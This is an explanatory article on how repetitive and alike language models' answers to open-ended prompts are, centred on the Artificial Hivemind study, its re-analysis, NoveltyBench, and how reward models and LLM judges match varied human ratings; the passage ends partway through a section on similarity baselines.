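# Mode collapse and cross-model similarity in language models on open-ended prompts, and their calibration where people's preferences differ

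## Repetition, similarity and calibration in language models

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Many of the prompts people give these models are open-ended, meaning that they allow several different, similarly good answers. Examples are requests for a slogan or a short story. Researchers have studied how much the answers to such prompts vary, both when one model receives the same prompt many times and when models from different companies receive it. They have also studied whether scores from the models that developers use to grade answers match the judgments of people, who often disagree about which answer is better.

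The usual example is the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models. The largest group of answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that the prompt actually sent was "Write a metaphor involving time". They ran the "about" version on 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 604 of the 750 answers (80.5%) mentioned a river.

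The example raises the questions of how varied the answers are and whether a model could score them as people would, when one reader likes the river and another finds it stale.

Mode collapse is a model's concentration on a few of the many answers it could give (in statistics, the mode is the most common value in a set). Within-model similarity is how alike one model's repeated answers to a prompt are, and between-model similarity is how alike different models' answers are. Papers also use the terms "intra-model" and "inter-model". Jiang and colleagues call the two kinds of similarity together the Artificial Hivemind.

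Model collapse, a different problem from mode collapse, is the decay of models that developers train on the output of earlier models. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues on it. Model collapse develops over successive rounds of training, whereas anyone can look for mode collapse in a single finished model by sending it the same prompt fifty times. Each problem can worsen the other. Jiang and colleagues warn that developers who take all their training text from a single model can make mode collapse worse and, in extreme cases, start a cycle of decay. Developers commonly mix the output of several models as a precaution, but this helps less if those models give similar answers.

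Liwei Jiang, a doctoral student at the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science, led the work on *Artificial Hivemind*. Her co-authors include colleagues at Washington, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI (Allen School, 2026). NeurIPS (2025), one of the main machine learning conferences, chose it as one of that year's four best papers. The selection committee praised its evidence on both repetition and scoring, and its dataset, Infinity-Chat, which contains real open-ended prompts and about 31,000 human ratings. The award came before the re-analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues have since revised their text.

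### How a model picks its words

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer is the product of all these steps:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

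Each factor depends on all the tokens before it, so early draws affect much of the later text. After the model continues "Time is a" with "river", words such as "current" and "shore" become likely, but "loom" does not.

One reason to draw tokens at random is that searching for a highly probable continuation can produce repetitive text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) compared the two methods in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, using GPT-2, a model far weaker than today's. They gave it the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. The search produced a continuation that repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over, while unrestricted random drawing produced a passage about "Bolivian Cavalleros" that had little to do with the story. They traced this second failure to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely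 but together come up often enough to derail a text. Most sampling settings are meant to keep some randomness while limiting draws from that tail.

A language model gives each possible next token a raw score u, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(u/t), where t is the temperature. At t = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and raising it makes the distribution more even.

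Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, drops the less likely ones, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%.

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) defines min-p sampling, which excludes any token whose probability is below a threshold. The threshold is a base value, such as 0.1, multiplied by the probability of the most likely token. It therefore varies only with that token's probability, and is high when one token is much more likely than the rest and low when no token is clearly the most likely.

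Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the settings with two unfinished sentences. One is from a fight scene and stops after "The battle that ensued". The other explains what causes a rainbow and stops after "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". The table gives the probabilities of some possible next words in per cent. Words omitted from the table account for the rest of each column.

| Sentence | Next word | Temperature 1 | Temperature 3 | Temperature 3, top-p 0.9 | Temperature 3, min-p 0.1 |
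|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle | was | 70.3 | 11.9 | 13.1 | 18.5 |
| Battle | lasted | 9.5 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 9.5 |
| Battle | between | 6.2 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| Battle | left | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| Rainbow | light | 98.3 | 34.4 | 38.2 | 80.9 |
| Rainbow | sunlight | 1.3 | 8.1 | 9.0 | 19.1 |
| Rainbow | water | 0.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 | dropped |

At temperature 1, "light" is about 76 times as likely as "sunlight". Temperature 3 reduces that ratio to its cube root, about 4, and shifts much of the probability to words that make no sense in the sentence. Top-p removes few of these words, because the distribution is now so flat that it takes a great many words to reach 90% of the probability. Min-p excludes words below a tenth of the top word's 34.4% probability, and "water" falls just under this 3.44% threshold. In the battle sentence, the same rule gives a threshold of only 1.19%, so many continuations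 remain.

For their main results, Jiang and colleagues used temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, which they describe as settings with a lot of randomness. But temperature 1 adds no variety beyond what is already in the model's probabilities, and top-p can only reduce it. With the probabilities in the table, these settings would leave four words for the battle sentence and one for the rainbow sentence, since "light" alone has a probability above 90%. Similarly, a model that gave "river" more than 90% after "Time is a" would write "river" every time. They also ran a second configuration with temperature 2, min-p 0.1 and top-p set to 1, which turns top-p off.

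All these settings act on single tokens. Two answers can make the same comparison with almost no words in common, for example if one describes a river that carries us along and the other a stream that bears us away. Counting shared words would miss this similarity.

### Putting a number on similarity

Researchers therefore usually compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces to represent a text, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Jiang and colleagues used OpenAI's commercial model text-embedding-3-small, which turns a text into 1,536 numbers by default, according to the company's developer guide, *Vector embeddings*. One can picture the list as an arrow in a space with 1,536 dimensions.

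Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such arrows a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the two lists multiplied number by number and then summed, and the bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. OpenAI scales every embedding to length 1, so the bottom is always 1 and only the top has to be computed. A value of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

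The method became practical for large collections in 2019, when *Sentence-BERT* adapted BERT, a language model of the time, to give each sentence its own embedding. This cut the time needed to find the closest pair among 10,000 sentences from 65 hours to about five seconds, plus a hundredth of a second for the cosines. Studies of repetition need this speed because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of answers. Fifty answers from one model make 1,225 pairs, and fifty answers from each of two models make 2,500 pairs across the two.

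Researchers summarize the similarity of a set of answers with the mean pairwise cosine, which is the average cosine similarity over all pairs. Suppose a model gives three metaphors, A, B and C, with similarities of 0.9 for A and B, 0.8 for A and C, and 0.7 for B and C. The mean is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.8. It would also be 0.8 if every pair had a similarity of exactly 0.8, so the mean alone does not show whether the answers are evenly alike or form a tight group with a few outliers.

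For comparison, Jiang and colleagues report similarities between 0.1 and 0.2 for answers paired at random from their whole collection, mostly answers to different prompts. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and often a format, which raises their similarity even if they don't repeat ideas. For this reason, Schaeffer and colleagues dispute how much a high cosine similarity proves.

The picture of a river group and a weaver group is also based on embeddings. Jiang and colleagues reduced each answer's 1,536 numbers to two with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the points vary most, and plotted each answer as a dot. An earlier caption, quoted by Schaeffer and colleagues, described "two primary clusters". The current caption describes "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection". The new wording is safer because dots that are close together in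 the plot may be far apart in the full space.

### Models that score answers

Developers first train a language model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The training that follows, called post-training, commonly includes supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, and preference training, which adjusts the model to produce more of what people liked. Sometimes another model supplies the preferences instead.

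People cannot read every answer a language model gives during training, so developers build a reward model to score the answers instead. They show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train the reward model on many of these choices so that it can give any new answer a single score. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly. If two metaphors are equally popular with readers but the reward model scores one well above the other, training favours the higher-scoring one. Jiang and colleagues give this as their reason for testing how reward models score open-ended answers.

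An LLM judge, which needs no such training, is a language model instructed to grade answers, for instance by giving each a mark from 1 to 5 after reading it with its prompt. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o and Prometheus, an open model already tuned for grading. They had the judges grade overall quality under one set of instructions, and helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness under another.

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens it is

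perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

If a model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the text's perplexity is 4, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens at each step. A lower perplexity means the text is more predictable. Any language model can be used to calculate perplexity without further training, and Jiang and colleagues treat a low value as a rough sign of quality.

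Low perplexity is a doubtful sign of quality in creative answers. Among the GPT-2 passages that Holtzman and colleagues examined, the most predictable were dull and repetitive, and had lower perplexity than human writing. They recommended aiming for text about as predictable as human text. A metaphor that readers enjoy because it surprises them may well get a poor perplexity score for the same reason.

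### What "calibration" means

On factual questions, calibration usually means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so about eighty of a hundred answers given with 80% confidence should be right. This definition does not apply to a request for a metaphor about time, which has no correct answer.

Calibration can also mean that a model's scores agree with average human ratings, which is how Jiang and colleagues use the word. They collected 25 ratings from 1 to 5 for each answer and calculated how strongly the average ratings correlate with scores from reward models, LLM judges and perplexity. They use averages because, they argue, people may prefer different answers even when the average ratings are close, and a good scoring model should then score those answers about equally. Correlation is a fairly lenient test of agreement because it measures whether two sets of numbers rise and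 fall together. A judge that scored every answer exactly one point too high would still get a perfect result.

Other researchers want a model to predict the spread of the ratings. Suppose all 25 people give one metaphor a 3, while for another metaphor twelve people give a 1, twelve give a 5 and one gives a 3. A model that scores both metaphors at 3 matches both averages perfectly, but its scores don't show that people disagree about the second. To be calibrated to the spread, it would have to predict nearly all 3s for the first metaphor and roughly equal numbers of 1s and 5s for the second. Jiang and colleagues did not ask the models to predict the spread. When they report poorer calibration on answers that divide people, they mean that the models' scores follow the average ratings less closely on those answers.

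## A set of open-ended prompts taken from real conversations

Earlier tests of repetition mostly used tasks that researchers had invented, such as asking a model for a random number or a name. Jiang and colleagues wanted prompts that people had typed for their own purposes, so they took them from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) built the collection by offering two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and demonstrations. One ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4, and users had to agree to the publication of their conversations. The researchers collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses between April 2023 and May 2024.

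### From a million conversations to 26,070 prompts

Jiang and colleagues kept English prompts of between 15 and 200 characters that users had sent to a GPT-4 model and that WildChat's own flags marked as neither toxic nor harmful. This left 37,426 prompts, equal to about 3.6% of WildChat's conversations. The language filter alone removes more than half of WildChat, since *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), another study of the same logs, counts 478,498 English conversations. GPT-4 handled about 24% of all conversations. If that share also holds for the English ones, roughly 115,000 remained before the filters for toxicity and length.

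The paper describes the prompts as single-turn, but some come from longer conversations. One record on the dataset's public page, *infinite chats taxonomy*, begins with a request for a speech by Gendry, a character in *Game of Thrones*. The user then asks for a dialogue instead, but only the first request became a prompt.

GPT-4o classified each prompt by whether the user wanted meaningful information, whether the message was only a greeting or a question about the model itself, and whether it called for a single answer or could have several valid ones. It labeled 26,070 prompts open-ended and 8,817 closed. About 2,500 fit neither group, presumably because they were greetings or gibberish.

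The closed group contains yes/no questions, questions with a precise answer ("How many atoms are contained in 6.71 grams of sulfur?") and what Jiang and colleagues call well-scoped writing tasks. The writing tasks are the hardest to classify. A request for an email thanking Kathy for her quick reply and confirming that her invoice has arrived is closed, while a request for an email to arrange a catch-up with a business contact is open-ended. Either email could be worded in many ways, but the person writing to Kathy had already decided what to say.

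GPT-4o also corrected spelling and unclear wording. In the Gendry request, for example, it changed "in king's road" to "on the King's Road". The models in the later experiments therefore received slightly tidier prompts than people had typed.

### What people asked for

Jiang and colleagues labelled about 100 of the open-ended prompts by hand and grouped the labels into 6 categories with 17 subcategories. GPT-4o then labelled the full set. It could give a prompt several labels and suggest new ones when the existing ones were not enough, and it suggested 314. The table gives the share of prompts with each label. Creative content and brainstorming have no subdivisions, so each counts as one subcategory.

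| Category | Subcategory | Share of prompts (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative content generation | – | 58.0 | "Generate a joke about electric vehicles." |
| Brainstorming and ideation | – | 15.2 | "Suggest a feature for a smartwatch designed specifically for senior citizens." |
| Open-endedness | Philosophical questions | 3.5 | "Is it impossible to know everything?" |
| Open-endedness | Abstract conceptual questions | 10.0 | "Is honey magical?" |
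| Open-endedness | Ambiguous everyday questions | 2.6 | "I have an apartment that costs about $100 a month. How do I survive?" |
| Open-endedness | Analytical and interpretive questions | 22.6 | "How do global economic inequalities shape international relations?" |
| Open-endedness | Speculative and hypothetical scenarios | 22.2 | "How might society evolve if telepathy became possible?" |
| Alternative perspectives | Value-laden questions | 2.3 | "Give me strong arguments as to why some people allow the death penalty." |
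| Alternative perspectives | Controversial questions | 2.5 | "Is there such a thing as a paradox of free speech?" |
| Alternative styles | Communication styles | 3.2 | "Write an email to organize a catch-up with a referral partner." |
| Alternative styles | Writing genres | 38.5 | A request for five tweets about El Salvador that imitate the internet humorist Dril |
| Information-seeking | Problem solving | 19.3 | "How do I code an online forum using LAMP?" |
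| Information-seeking | Decision support | 2.2 | "What is the best investment if I invest 60,000 euros?" |
| Information-seeking | Skill development | 23.5 | "How can I make a zombie survivor game on Scratch?" |
| Information-seeking | Recommendations | 11.0 | "What is a good secondhand market laptop for learning Python?" |
| Information-seeking | Concept explanations | 23.6 | "What are the benefits of hardwood flooring over other types?" |
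| Information-seeking | Personal advice | 4.1 | A question about whether to help pay for a house that the user's girlfriend is buying |

The shares add up to about 264%, so prompts have about 2.6 of these labels on average. One user asked for a television advertisement for a Rathian, a monster from the video game series *Monster Hunter*, hinting that she would make a good wife. GPT-4o labelled this as creative content, as a writing genre and as a hypothetical scenario. The 15.2% for brainstorming also includes prompts with other labels. Jiang and colleagues single out that figure because these users rely on the model for ideas, so uniform answers might narrow the range of ideas people have.

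The labels are fairly rough. The dataset page also has a request for a shorter Rathian advertisement, which GPT-4o gave a fourth label, abstract conceptual question. When people checked GPT-4o's labels, they agreed with 74.7% of them, which Jiang and colleagues consider comparable to typical human accuracy at such work. That level of agreement is high enough to conclude that creative requests are very common in the set, but too low to interpret small differences, such as the one between concept explanations and skill development.

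### The hundred prompts behind the similarity results

Most of the 26,070 prompts serve only to show what people ask for. The similarity tests use 100 of them, called Infinity-Chat100. A smaller test rephrases 30 of those 100 to see whether the answers change. The human ratings cover answers to 50 of the 100, with 15 single answers and 10 pairs of answers per prompt.

Jiang and colleagues recruited 86 people through Prolific, a site for paid research volunteers, to check whether the 100 prompts were open-ended. All were fluent in English and had some education beyond high school. Three people judged each prompt. A majority judged 89 of the prompts open-ended, and at least one person judged each of the other 11 open-ended. Those 11 stayed in the similarity tests, even though most of their judges thought they had one fairly fixed answer.

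Participants also estimated how many reasonable answers a prompt could have:

| Estimated number of answers | Share of judgements (%) |
|---|---|
| More than 20 | 34.66 |
| 10 to 20 | 14.74 |
| 3 to 10 | 31.87 |
| Fewer than 3 | 18.73 |

These percentages match 87, 37, 80 and 47 judgements out of 251, although three judgements on each of 100 prompts would make 300. The question began "If the query is open-ended", so the other 49 are probably missing because people skipped it after saying that the prompt was not open-ended. Counting these 49 as "fewer than 3" would raise that share to 32% and lower the share for more than 20 answers to 29%.

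People's estimates for the same prompt also differed a lot. For one prompt, the three judges chose fewer than 3, 10 to 20, and more than 20. Jiang and colleagues therefore made only a coarse split, calling a prompt highly open-ended if any of its three judges chose "more than 20". They found that the models' answers were only slightly less alike on those prompts.

In *Reach Into The CHOIR*, Wigler and Tsfasman (2026) later scored the same 100 prompts by how wide a range of answers models could produce. They repeatedly asked nine models for ranked lists of answers, grouped items with similar meanings, and gave each prompt a width score, which rises with the number of groups and falls as the models' lists overlap more. Metaphors about time and the meaning of life were among the widest. The lowest band contained 24 prompts, and the narrowest included requests for a single named thing, paraphrases,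 and stories for which the user had already supplied much of the plot. One story prompt that Jiang and colleagues print has a prince order a magic sword from Amazon and slay a dragon with it, so any two writers who follow it will produce similar stories.

The width score comes from the models' own lists, so it can't establish how many good answers a prompt has. If all nine models overlook the same good answers, the prompt looks narrower than it is. Still, both this study and the human check suggest that the 100 prompts range from very open to quite confined, so some of the similarity between answers may come from the user's instructions.

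### Whose prompts these are

Infinity-Chat reflects the people who used one free chatbot. Zhao and colleagues think most of these users had some connection to the IT world, given where the chatbot was hosted, and note that links on the forum site Reddit may have brought in many users from a few communities. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, they classified 61.9% of the opening English prompts as creative or assisted writing, so Infinity-Chat's high share of creative requests probably predates GPT-4o's selection. Other chatbots attract different requests. *WildVis* (2024), a paper on a tool for exploring chat logs, compares WildChat with LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of a million conversations. WildChat had more creative writing and a cluster of requests for Midjourney image-generation prompts, while LMSYS-Chat-1M had a cluster about chemistry.

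Prompts were also limited to 200 characters, or about 35 English words. The average user message in WildChat is about 296 tokens, though a few very long messages raise that average, and about 41% of the conversations go beyond one exchange. People who paste in a draft or explain their situation give the model specific details, so the answers they receive would probably differ more from one user to the next. A prompt such as "Name one meaning of life" gives the model almost no such details. Infinity-Chat is therefore better suited to showing what a model writes by default than to estimating how similar the answers people receive are over a whole conversation.

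All the prompts are in English. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how far their findings apply elsewhere, but they expect similar repetition in other languages because developers use overlapping training data and methods.

### NoveltyBench and narrower tests

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), which tests how varied a model's answers are, also draws on WildChat. Zhang and colleagues noticed that a few internet addresses had contributed a disproportionate number of conversations, which tilted the topics towards subjects such as anime, so they removed duplicates by address. Jiang and colleagues list no such step, which may be why their printed examples include two requests for instrumental music to suit a rainy night. Zhang and colleagues also told GPT-4o to reject requests for code and requests to rewrite a given text, both of which appear in Infinity-Chat.

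This produced 1,000 prompts. To check the filter, Zhang and colleagues labelled 50 prompts that GPT-4o had accepted and 50 that it had rejected, and agreed with it on 85%. Checking rejected prompts can reveal open-ended ones that the filter wrongly removed. The human check of Infinity-Chat covered only prompts that GPT-4o had accepted.

NoveltyBench also has 100 prompts that its creators chose by hand, in four categories:

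- randomness, such as rolling an imaginary 20-sided die
- factual questions with many correct answers, such as naming a capital city in Africa
- creative writing, such as telling a riddle
- subjective questions, such as which car was the best to buy in 2023

Eight people wrote an answer to each of these prompts, so the models' answers can be compared with human ones. They suggested the names Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg for a dappled-gray filly living in the mountains. They also named eight different cars. Two named Maryam Mirzakhani when asked for a winner of the Fields Medal, the mathematics prize, and the rest each named someone else.

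The eight people were the researchers themselves, all at one institution, so Zhang and colleagues treat the variety in their answers as an approximate lower bound on the variety of people's answers in general. This is reasonable for the car question, because people who work together may have similar tastes and incomes. But the eight also knew that the benchmark was about variety, which may have made them avoid obvious answers. The answer that called a horse Greg could be an example.

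The hand-picked prompts are also easier than much of what people ask a chatbot. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), which used NoveltyBench to test a method for more varied output, calls these prompts intentionally simple and notes that the answers are often short. It therefore also tests the method on WildChat prompts and long-form story writing.

Simple prompts have an advantage when the correct spread of answers is known. A fair 20-sided die lands on each number 5% of the time, so a model's rolls can be compared with that directly, without embeddings or human raters. People do not match the ideal either. The eight human rolls in NoveltyBench average 15.4, compared with an expected 10.5 for a fair die. But a model could learn to imitate dice well and still give everyone the same advice or plot. Infinity-Chat is much closer to everyday use,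 but it contains no human-written answers, and for most of its prompts nobody knows how varied a good set of answers should be.

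## How often one model repeats itself

To measure repetition, Jiang and colleagues sent each of the 100 prompts in Infinity-Chat100 to each model 50 times, which produced 5,000 answers per model. Each request was independent, so the model could not see its earlier answers. The temperature was 1, top-p was 0.9, and the limit was 2,048 tokens per answer.

They then calculated the mean pairwise cosine of the 50 answers to each prompt. If e₁ … e₅₀ are the embeddings of model m's answers to prompt q, it is

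s(m, q) = (1/1225) × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j

Finally, they sorted the 100 averages into bands 0.1 wide and reported the share of prompts in each band. So a model with 61% of prompts in the top band gave answers with an average similarity above 0.9 on 61 of the 100 prompts.

### Results across models

Jiang and colleagues ran more than 70 models and show 25 in detail, choosing the strongest or largest from each major family. For these 25, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of model-prompt pairs, above 0.9 in about 44%, and below 0.7 in about 8%.

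Across all 79 models in the appendix, the share above 0.8 falls to about 70%. For the 54 models outside the main group, it is about 66%. The headline figure therefore describes large, capable models better than language models in general.

The table shows some of the 25, with the percentage of prompts in each range.

| Model | Above 0.9 | 0.8 to 0.9 | Below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 55 | 37 | 8 |
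| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 51 | 36 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59 | 27 | 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53 | 32 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42 | 39 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 43 | 38 | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51 | 30 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 | 44 | 33 |
| Command R+ | 24 | 32 | 44 |

The models' ranking depends on the threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the largest share above 0.9, but Alibaba's Qwen-Max has the largest share above 0.8. There were only 100 prompts, so differences of a few percentage points between models mean little.

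Small models repeat themselves much less. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the share of prompts above 0.8 is 24% for the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The share rises to 55% at 3 billion parameters and 80% at 32 billion, then drops slightly to 74% at 72 billion. But size can't explain everything, because Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B are the same size and have shares of 67% and 81%.

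A low score does not necessarily mean the answers are good. Jiang and colleagues did not measure answer quality in this test, and a small model that misunderstands a prompt in several ways will also produce varied text.

Most averages still exceeded 0.8 when Jiang and colleagues switched to min-p sampling at temperature 2, so the sampling settings alone don't seem to explain the repetition.

### More open prompts and reworded prompts

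Jiang and colleagues conclude that models do not necessarily give more diverse answers to prompts that people perceive as more open. They tested 42 models using their coarse split of the prompts. The average similarity was 0.800 for the highly open-ended prompts, which at least one judge thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.837 for the rest.

The difference is in the expected direction, and the rough split may understate it. One judge's estimate was enough to put a prompt in the highly open-ended group, so that group also included prompts the other two judges considered narrower. This would bring the two averages closer together. The test is therefore stronger evidence that similarity stays high on fairly open prompts than that openness hardly matters.

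A second test checked whether the repetition depends on a prompt's exact wording. A model might usually give one answer to "Write a metaphor involving time" and another to a paraphrase of that prompt. Users who phrase the same request differently would then still get varied answers.

Jiang and colleagues took 30 of the 100 prompts and had GPT-4.1 write four paraphrases of each. An LLM judge checked that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. The 42 models then gave 20 answers to every version. Answers to the same original prompt had an average similarity of 0.821, compared with 0.781 between answers to the original and answers to its paraphrases.

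Rewording a prompt made a difference of only 0.04. In one example, the answers compare time to a river whichever version of the prompt the models received. In another, the resemblance is more superficial, with many answers using the word "profound" in their first sentence. The paraphrases stayed close to the original meaning, so this result does not cover prompts where people add their own details or ask for a particular style.

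### The same measurement on newer models

Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 or early 2025. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the within-model measurement on 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only two of the 15, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, were also in the original study. The team chose 12 topics before collecting any data, asked each model for metaphors about them, and sampled 50 answers per model and topic, 9,000 in total.

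They used the same embedding model and the same settings, except that they set only the temperature for the six Anthropic models, because Anthropic advises against setting top-p as well.

Their main statistic was Rao's quadratic entropy, Q, a measure of diversity from ecology. Here it is the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity over all 50 × 50 combinations of answers. These combinations include each answer paired with itself, which always contributes zero. Removing the 50 self-pairs gives the ordinary average similarity:

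average cosine = 1 − (50/49) × Q

Averaged over the 15 models and 12 topics, Q was about 0.191, which gives an average similarity of 0.805. Time had the highest average, at 0.854, followed by change (0.850) and the Internet (0.845). Beauty (0.768) and food (0.741) had the lowest. Six of the 12 topics were above 0.8. A second embedding model, Google's EmbeddingGemma, gave an overall average of 0.831, but scores from different embedding models are not on the same scale.

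Schaeffer and colleagues consider this consistent with the original result, even though they dispute what a similarity of 0.8 proves. They argue that if newer models had stopped repeating themselves, the average would have fallen. This is reasonable, but the two studies used different prompts, so the comparison could miss a modest improvement. The new test also covers only metaphors, whereas the original 100 prompts include essays, slogans, jokes and requests for advice.

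Some newer models also complicate the measurement by offering several answers at once. When asked for a metaphor about time, five of the 15 sometimes gave a list of metaphors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 86% of its answers. None of the five OpenAI models did this. The embedding method treats each list as one text, so a model that gives much the same list every time will have a high similarity score, even though each user has several metaphors to choose from.

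### Counting distinct answers

NoveltyBench counts how many distinct answers a model gives when asked the same thing repeatedly, because an average similarity does not show this. Zhang and colleagues treat two answers as distinct only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Otherwise, they call the answers functionally equivalent. For example, two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one answer.

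To automate this judgement, they labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and used 1,000 of them to train a classifier to decide whether two answers are equivalent. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79% of the remaining 100 pairs. They had also tried existing measures of text overlap and similarity, but these diverged from human judgement.

The benchmark collects ten answers to each of its 1,100 prompts at temperature 1 and sorts them one at a time:

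1. The first answer starts a class.
2. The classifier compares each later answer with a randomly chosen member of each existing class.
3. The answer joins the first class that matches, or starts a new one if none does.

The score, distinct₁₀, is the final number of classes. It is 1 if all ten answers are equivalent and 10 if no two are.

The classifier's errors can add up over these comparisons. If it wrongly separated one in five equivalent pairs, and the errors were independent, a model that gave ten equivalent answers would score about 2 instead of 1. The effect is probably smaller for nearly identical answers, which are easy to match. The classifier can also wrongly match answers that differ, which lowers the score. The order of the answers can change the score too, because A may match B and B may match C without A matching C. Small differences between models are therefore less reliable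 than large ones.

Of the 20 models Zhang and colleagues tested, 12 averaged fewer than three distinct answers out of ten. Most models were also less varied than the eight people who answered the hand-picked prompts. The next table shows the results for 11 of the models, and the share of prompts in the test by Jiang and colleagues on which the average similarity among a model's own answers exceeded 0.8. The utility column scores variety and quality together, out of 10.

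| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility | Prompts above 0.8 similarity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 | 39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 | 81 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 | 76 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 | 87 |
| Command R+ | 2.79 | 3.08 | 56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 | 81 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.04 | 2.67 | 86 |
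| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.85 | 2.73 | 85 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 | 83 |

Although they used different prompts and different ways of comparing answers, both studies found that the smallest models vary most and that the Claude models and Gemini 1.5 Pro repeat themselves a lot. The results differ for Command R+, which had by far the lowest share of high-similarity prompts among the large models in one study but gave about as many distinct answers as GPT-4o in the other. The two teams may have tested different releases of these models, or Command R+ may vary its wording or format without offering the user anything new.

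Zhang and colleagues found that larger models in a family often give less varied answers than smaller ones. One exception is GPT-4o, which gave 2.88 distinct answers, slightly more than the 2.65 from the smaller GPT-4o mini.

The utility score shows how much of the variety is worth having. It imagines a user who reads one answer and then has an 80% chance of asking for another each time. With k answers and patience p = 0.8, it is

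utilityₖ = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × newᵢ × uᵢ

Here newᵢ is 1 if answer i is the first in its class and 0 otherwise. The answer's quality, uᵢ, ranges from 1 to 10, and Zhang and colleagues derive it from a reward model's score. Later answers count for less because fewer users reach them. A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score 2.24, compared with 10 for ten different perfect answers.

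By this measure, much of Llama 3.2 1B's variety is of little use. It gave the most distinct answers of all 20 models, but its utility was below GPT-4o's. Gemma 2 2B had fewer distinct answers and the highest utility. When Zhang and colleagues set the patience to zero, so that only the first answer counted, larger models did better than smaller ones. The larger models' advantage shrank as patience increased, because their later answers were more often repeats. These results depend on the reward model's quality scores, which may not match readers' opinions of an unusual joke or story.

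The scores date from April 2025, and of the models scored, only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are also among the 15 in the newer similarity test. Researchers still use NoveltyBench, mainly to test ways of increasing variety. For example, *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (2026) reports that a prompting method called PRISM raised GPT-4o mini's distinct-answer score by 28%. The leading models of 2026 appear to have no published NoveltyBench scores, so the evidence that newer models still repeat themselves comes mainly from comparing embeddings.

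## What an embedding similarity score does and does not measure

Whether an average similarity of 0.8 between a model's answers is high depends on what the average would be if the model did not repeat its ideas. Jiang and colleagues give a figure of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers. Schaeffer and colleagues first checked this figure using answers from 43 open models that Jiang's team had shared with them, and got a median of about 0.11 for pairs that answer different prompts. One such pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and a hundred words on what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen.

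Answers to the same prompt at least share a topic, so Schaeffer and colleagues propose a harder comparison, between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. For example, one metaphor might compare time to a river and another might compare it to a thief who steals hours.

### A baseline from different ideas

They built this baseline in two ways. For the first, they took the 50 prompts that have human ratings and sorted each prompt's answers into groups with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense clusters of embeddings. HDBSCAN gave usable groups for only 16 prompts. For the other 34, it found too few groups or too many, or left most answers ungrouped, so they used a method that divides the answers into a fixed number of groups, here five. They then kept only pairs of answers from different groups, which had a median similarity of 0.723.

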